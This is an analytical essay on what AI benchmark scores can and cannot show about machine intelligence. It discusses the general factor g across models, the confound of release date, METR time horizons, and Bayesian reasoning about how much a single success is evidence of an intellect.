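Most people who follow AI never look inside a model or run an experiment on one. They see charts of rising benchmark scores, which give the share of a fixed set of tasks that each system gets right. These charts are good evidence that performance has improved, but it is harder to say whether they are also evidence about the capacity for intelligence. To answer that, it helps to compare systems with one another before comparing this year's systems with last year's.

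### How psychologists infer a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed that a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains it. Psychologists measure the tendency with a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in exact proportion and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. Across a wide range of tests, the correlation between scores on any two tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50.

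In the simplest version of Spearman's model, a person's score on each test depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. A test's *loading*, λ, is its correlation with *g*. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂.

So if three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations between them are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Nobody can observe *g*, so psychologists work backwards from the correlations:

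λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃ = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so λ₁ = 0.9.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the squares are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, so on average the factor accounts for about 65% of the variation. In people the figure is usually between 40% and 50%. Three positively correlated tests will usually fit a single factor, but with four or more the model can fail, because a test must have roughly the same loading whichever two others it is grouped with.

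In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied this method to language models instead of people. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, which left 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, but that statistical model did not work, and they settled on one with a single narrower factor for reading and knowledge.

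The general factor may be stronger in machines than in people partly because of how the tests work. Machines don't get tired, so their tests can have hundreds of questions, which reduces how much chance errors weaken the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and none involved spatial reasoning. A wider range might have given a weaker factor.

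Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence (the ability to deal with something new) or *achievement* (what a system has learned). A language model has learned from so much text that it is hard to know which test questions are new to it. They therefore called the factor "artificial general ability". A general factor means that scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, whether they are high or low. Ilić and Gignac pointed out that psychologists find one among people at every level of ability, so a group of poor systems could show one as clearly as a group of excellent ones.

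### Whether the factor is only progress over time

Later studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

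Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu mentions another study, of 60 models, that found eight. The studies used different tests and rules for deciding when a factor is real, so the number of factors depends partly on the method.

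The general factor may itself reflect only progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone would make their scores correlate. Height and vocabulary correlate among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age, but this isn't evidence of a general factor behind them.

Zhu tested for this by removing from each score the part that the model's release date predicts. The first factor then explained 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, although with so few models the true fall might be zero or more than 30 points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did something similar with 19 models and five benchmarks, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor but apparently not most of it. Among models of the same age, those that do better on one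 benchmark still tend to do better on others.

Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, though the later group contains only four models with complete scores. Zhu's larger and more recent sample gives little reason to think the general factor is disappearing, but it doesn't refute Krakauer because it uses different benchmarks.

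### A capacity that every system shares

Suppose that three systems take a test of mathematics and a test of reading, and that we then add 40 points to every score.

| System | Mathematics | Reading | Mathematics + 40 | Reading + 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.5 both before and after the change, because a correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average for its test. System A's mathematics score and the average both rose by 40 points, so System A is still 10 points below average.

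If the 40 points were what an intellect contributes, the correlations would be the same whether all three systems had an intellect or none did, and so would any factor that a psychologist inferred from them. This method therefore can't distinguish a capacity that every system has from one that every system lacks.

The method could detect an intellect that only some systems had. If only C received the extra 40 points, its scores would be 80 and 70, and the correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.97. But more training data or a bigger budget would also raise C's scores on both tests, and we couldn't tell from the correlation alone which of the three was responsible.

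The same is true of people. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) argued that *g* is a variable on which people differ, not a mechanism inside each person. They were answering a psychologist who had described *g* as a mental mechanism that evolved to solve unfamiliar problems, such as how to cross a flooded river. They contrasted *g* with the ability to learn a language, which a scientist could discover by studying a single child, because any normal infant shows it. Nobody could discover *g* by studying one person, because it exists only as a pattern in the differences between people.

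This contrast closely matches the one between the capacity for intelligence and its degree. The ability to learn a language, which nearly everyone has, is the kind of example Kenny gives of a capacity. Children differ in how fast they learn to talk, but we do not need those differences to know that the ability exists. *g* concerns only differences in degree, so a capacity-first philosopher could not use it as scientific proof that an intellect exists, nor could a critic refute that claim by disproving *g*.

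Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test. Asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he looks at the numbers, holds them in memory, tries out some rules, suddenly sees that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not a separate step in it. Einstein scores higher than his neighbour John because he is more intelligent, but this is a fact about how the two differ and doesn't describe what happened in Einstein's head. Two people with the same score may have used different methods. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each imaginary person had a different internal structure, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the group very well.

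Weinberger rejected the idea that a cause can work only at the level of differences between people. He argued that if a hidden variable causes anything, it must do so within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions that hidden-variable models need. If Weinberger is right, showing that *g* is a cause requires evidence about individuals as well as correlations between people.

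The correlations might not even come from a single source. Krakauer mentions an alternative that goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Suppose every test draws equally on six unrelated abilities and any two tests share four. The correlation between them is then 4/6, or about 0.67, not far below what Ilić and Gignac found, although no general ability exists. This would fit the mixture of mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models. It is difficult to decide between Thomson's explanation and Spearman's in people, but researchers can at least disable a mechanism in a language model and see which scores fall.

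A degree-first philosopher might not mind which explanation is right. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) treats concepts such as strength and intelligence as "bundles of useful correlations". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. If Tyson would beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting, it would be pointless to ask which of them is stronger. The word is still useful, but only because different kinds of strength tend to go together. People with strong arms, for example, usually have strong legs.

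The general factor supports this use of "more intelligent". If scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, one number is a reasonable summary of them. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry that any single scale is arbitrary, but only for the kinds of task that people have put into benchmarks. The correlation doesn't show whether the systems have an intellect.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

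The AI pioneer Herbert Simon claimed that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that they would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that AI researchers were counting any movement towards their goal as progress. By that standard, he joked, the first person to climb a tree could say that he was on his way to the moon. *The New Yorker* reported the remark in June 1966, and a note by Adler preserves it. Dreyfus also compared the researchers to alchemists, which gave him the title of his report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

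The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because we know how far away the moon is. The tallest trees are a little over 100 metres high, and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The climber does get nearer to the moon, but his method stops working almost at once.

Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes a gap between the top of the tree and the moon. Nobody knows how far away an intellect is, or whether better performance leads there, so anyone who uses the comparison against AI has to show that there is a similar gap. AI researchers might instead be climbing a mountain whose summit is hidden in cloud, where every metre brings them closer to the top.

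Dreyfus did try to show there was a gap. In his report he argued that some forms of information cannot be programmed, and he sorted intelligent activities by whether machines could manage them. His claim is therefore partly about what machines can do, and their later performance can test it. He might still have been right about the methods of his time, since the programs he criticised mostly followed rules that people had written, while current language models learn from examples. Feser's gap is different because he thinks it would remain even if machines could do everything people can.

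But a researcher who says that a higher score brings a machine closer to having an intellect is also assuming that better performance leads to intellect. If the two are separate, the researcher has to explain why one would lead to the other. A man who climbs a tree to reach the moon is right that he has gained height, but wrong that climbing will get him there.

No one has a theory of what mark an intellect would leave on a chart of benchmark scores, if it leaves one at all. For melting ice, we know what to look for. Its temperature stays at 0°C until it has all melted, so a chart of the temperature has a flat stretch there. A sudden rise in benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to show that an intellect had just appeared. In the small network that learned to add on a loop of 113, accuracy on new sums jumped only after the general method had been forming for some time.

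### What has improved and what has not

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, with length defined as the estimated time a skilled person would need. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the best horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Six years of doubling at that rate multiplies the horizon by more than 1,000. In November 2026, after studying internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

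A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long a machine can think. A model may finish in minutes a task that would take a person a day. If the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, the model still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best models' scores on it have continued to rise. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues give each model one number for its capability. They found that this number predicts the model's benchmark scores well, though it does not predict everything. They cite another analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness". Models at one end of this dimension were strong at writing programs but poor at vision and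 mathematics, as many of Anthropic's Claude models were at the time.

The clearest gains are in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems. In his October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he reported that models had reached 94% by September.

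The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later. A model can get a high benchmark score from memory if the answers leaked into its training text. This could not have happened with the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a proof to leak. For the same reason, Maudlin's lookup table doesn't help explain the result.

Claude's share of the proof is less clear. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI's share is clearer in a result published the same week by the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to check, simplify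 and clarify them.

Models have done much worse at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

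These results fit the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program but can't reliably mark a research proposal. Developers can therefore let a model practise on proofs and programs millions of times and reward each success.

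The weak result on research proposals is poor evidence that the machines have no reason, though Descartes would have taken such unevenness as a sign of it. An intelligent lawyer who had never worked on AI safety might also do little better than chance, and nobody would conclude that she had no intellect. The result does show that we can't infer how well a system will judge research from an impressive score in mathematics, so we should be careful when estimating how much intelligence it has.

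### How much a success should change the probability

Whether a success is evidence of an intellect depends on how likely it would have been without one. Suppose that we start by giving a system a probability of 0.2 of having the capacity for intelligence. It then succeeds at some demanding task. We think that a system with the capacity would succeed with probability 0.9, and that a system without it would succeed with probability *b*. The new probability is

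P(capacity if success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *b*).

If 20 of 100 systems have the capacity, on average 18 of those 20 succeed. The table shows, for three values of *b*, how many of the other 80 succeed and what share of all the successful systems has the capacity.

| Who might accept this value | *b* | Successes with the capacity | Successes without it | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
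| Adler | 0.05 | 18 | 4 | 18/22, about 0.82 |
| A moderate sceptic | 0.6 | 18 | 48 | 18/66, about 0.27 |
| Feser | 0.9 | 18 | 72 | 18/90, exactly 0.2 |

All three people see the same success and begin with the same probability that the machine has an intellect. Adler thought a machine without conceptual thought would almost certainly fail to converse, so a success should raise his probability a lot. A moderate sceptic thinks training on so much human writing would often produce the same success without any intellect, so the sceptic's probability should rise only a little. Feser thinks a good enough simulation would succeed as often as the real thing, so his probability should not change.

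The figures are only illustrations, and 0.2 is too high for two of the three. Adler argued that no material thing could think, and Feser in effect starts at zero. But the calculation shows that their disagreement is about *b* and need not extend to the benchmark or probability theory.

Evidence can help resolve that disagreement. If simple programs that nobody credits with an intellect do well on a test, *b* is high for that test, as Vakde's 67-cent network showed for the first version of ARC-AGI. If the answers were secret or nobody knew them, memory is a less likely explanation and *b* falls. Studies of a model's internal workings can also show which explanations are possible.

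This helps us judge Chen and colleagues' complaint that sceptics retreat before each new success. Many people once thought that a machine would need real intelligence to play excellent chess. Then programs beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of positions. People could see how the programs did it, so they had a good reason to change their minds. Someone who raises *b* for this kind of reason is learning from the result. But a sceptic who says "a machine has done it, so it can't need an intellect" has assumed that the machine has no intellect, and on that reasoning no success could count as evidence that it has one.

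A surprising result isn't necessarily strong evidence either. Hardly anyone expected 94% on FrontierMath in 2026. If a person thought such a score was very unlikely whether or not a system had an intellect, and equally so in both cases, the score should change her view of how fast AI is improving but not of whether the system has an intellect.

### Why further gains can stop counting

Repeated successes seem to strengthen the case. For the moderate sceptic, each one is 1.5 times as likely with the capacity as without it. If five successes were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.65.

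Benchmark successes are seldom independent. Suppose the sceptic has already seen a system do well on one mathematics benchmark. Whatever enabled it to do so, whether or not it has an intellect, will probably enable it to do well on a second benchmark of the same kind. If she now expects another success with probability 0.95 whether or not the system has an intellect, her probability that it has one will stay at 0.27 after that success, and after ten more like it.

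The general factor matters here because scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated that we can often predict a new score from the old ones. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of paid professional work and similar tasks, hiding each one in turn. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden one, and a more detailed summary raised this only to 81%. Readers who know a model's earlier scores may therefore learn little from a news report that it has also done well on another test.

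A benchmark can also stop being informative once the best models score above 90%, because, as Krakauer notes, their scores then hardly differ. A rise from 94% to 97% on FrontierMath might matter to someone who needs reliable answers, but it should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the model has an intellect, because by then both hypotheses predict the rise.

A new result is useful evidence about the capacity only if the two hypotheses still make different predictions about it. A system that solved an entirely unfamiliar problem at the first attempt would meet Landgrebe and Smith's condition. A system that learned mathematics from as little text as a student reads would also be informative, since it would have much less to imitate. Neither system would necessarily score higher than current models, so a lower score reached in one of these ways could be better evidence of an intellect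 than a higher one.

### What a report of progress can claim

Models have gone from solving few of FrontierMath's problems to solving nearly all of them. It is also fair to say that AI has become more intelligent, if that means performing better across the tasks people have tested.

Rising scores alone do not show that AI is *closer to having an intellect*. That claim also needs a reason to think that the success was less likely without an intellect, or that the quantity behind the rising scores is one that leads to an intellect. The scores also do not show that AI has improved enormously but is still only imitating intelligence. A writer who adds "only" has taken Feser's side and should give an argument for it.

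Many decisions don't depend on which view is right. A system that can find and exploit weaknesses in a hospital's computers endangers the hospital whether or not it understands what a hospital is. A company that wants its invoices checked needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, and a government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do. A benchmark can be the right kind of evidence for such decisions if its tasks resemble the real ones.

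Risk decisions also depend on what a system would do in untested situations, and a benchmark score is a much less reliable guide to that. An engineer can look for general methods inside the system, or change the conditions and see whether it still succeeds. Those investigations overlap with the search for an intellect, but the engineer doesn't have to decide whether the system thinks to find out whether it will still work, or still be dangerous, when conditions change.
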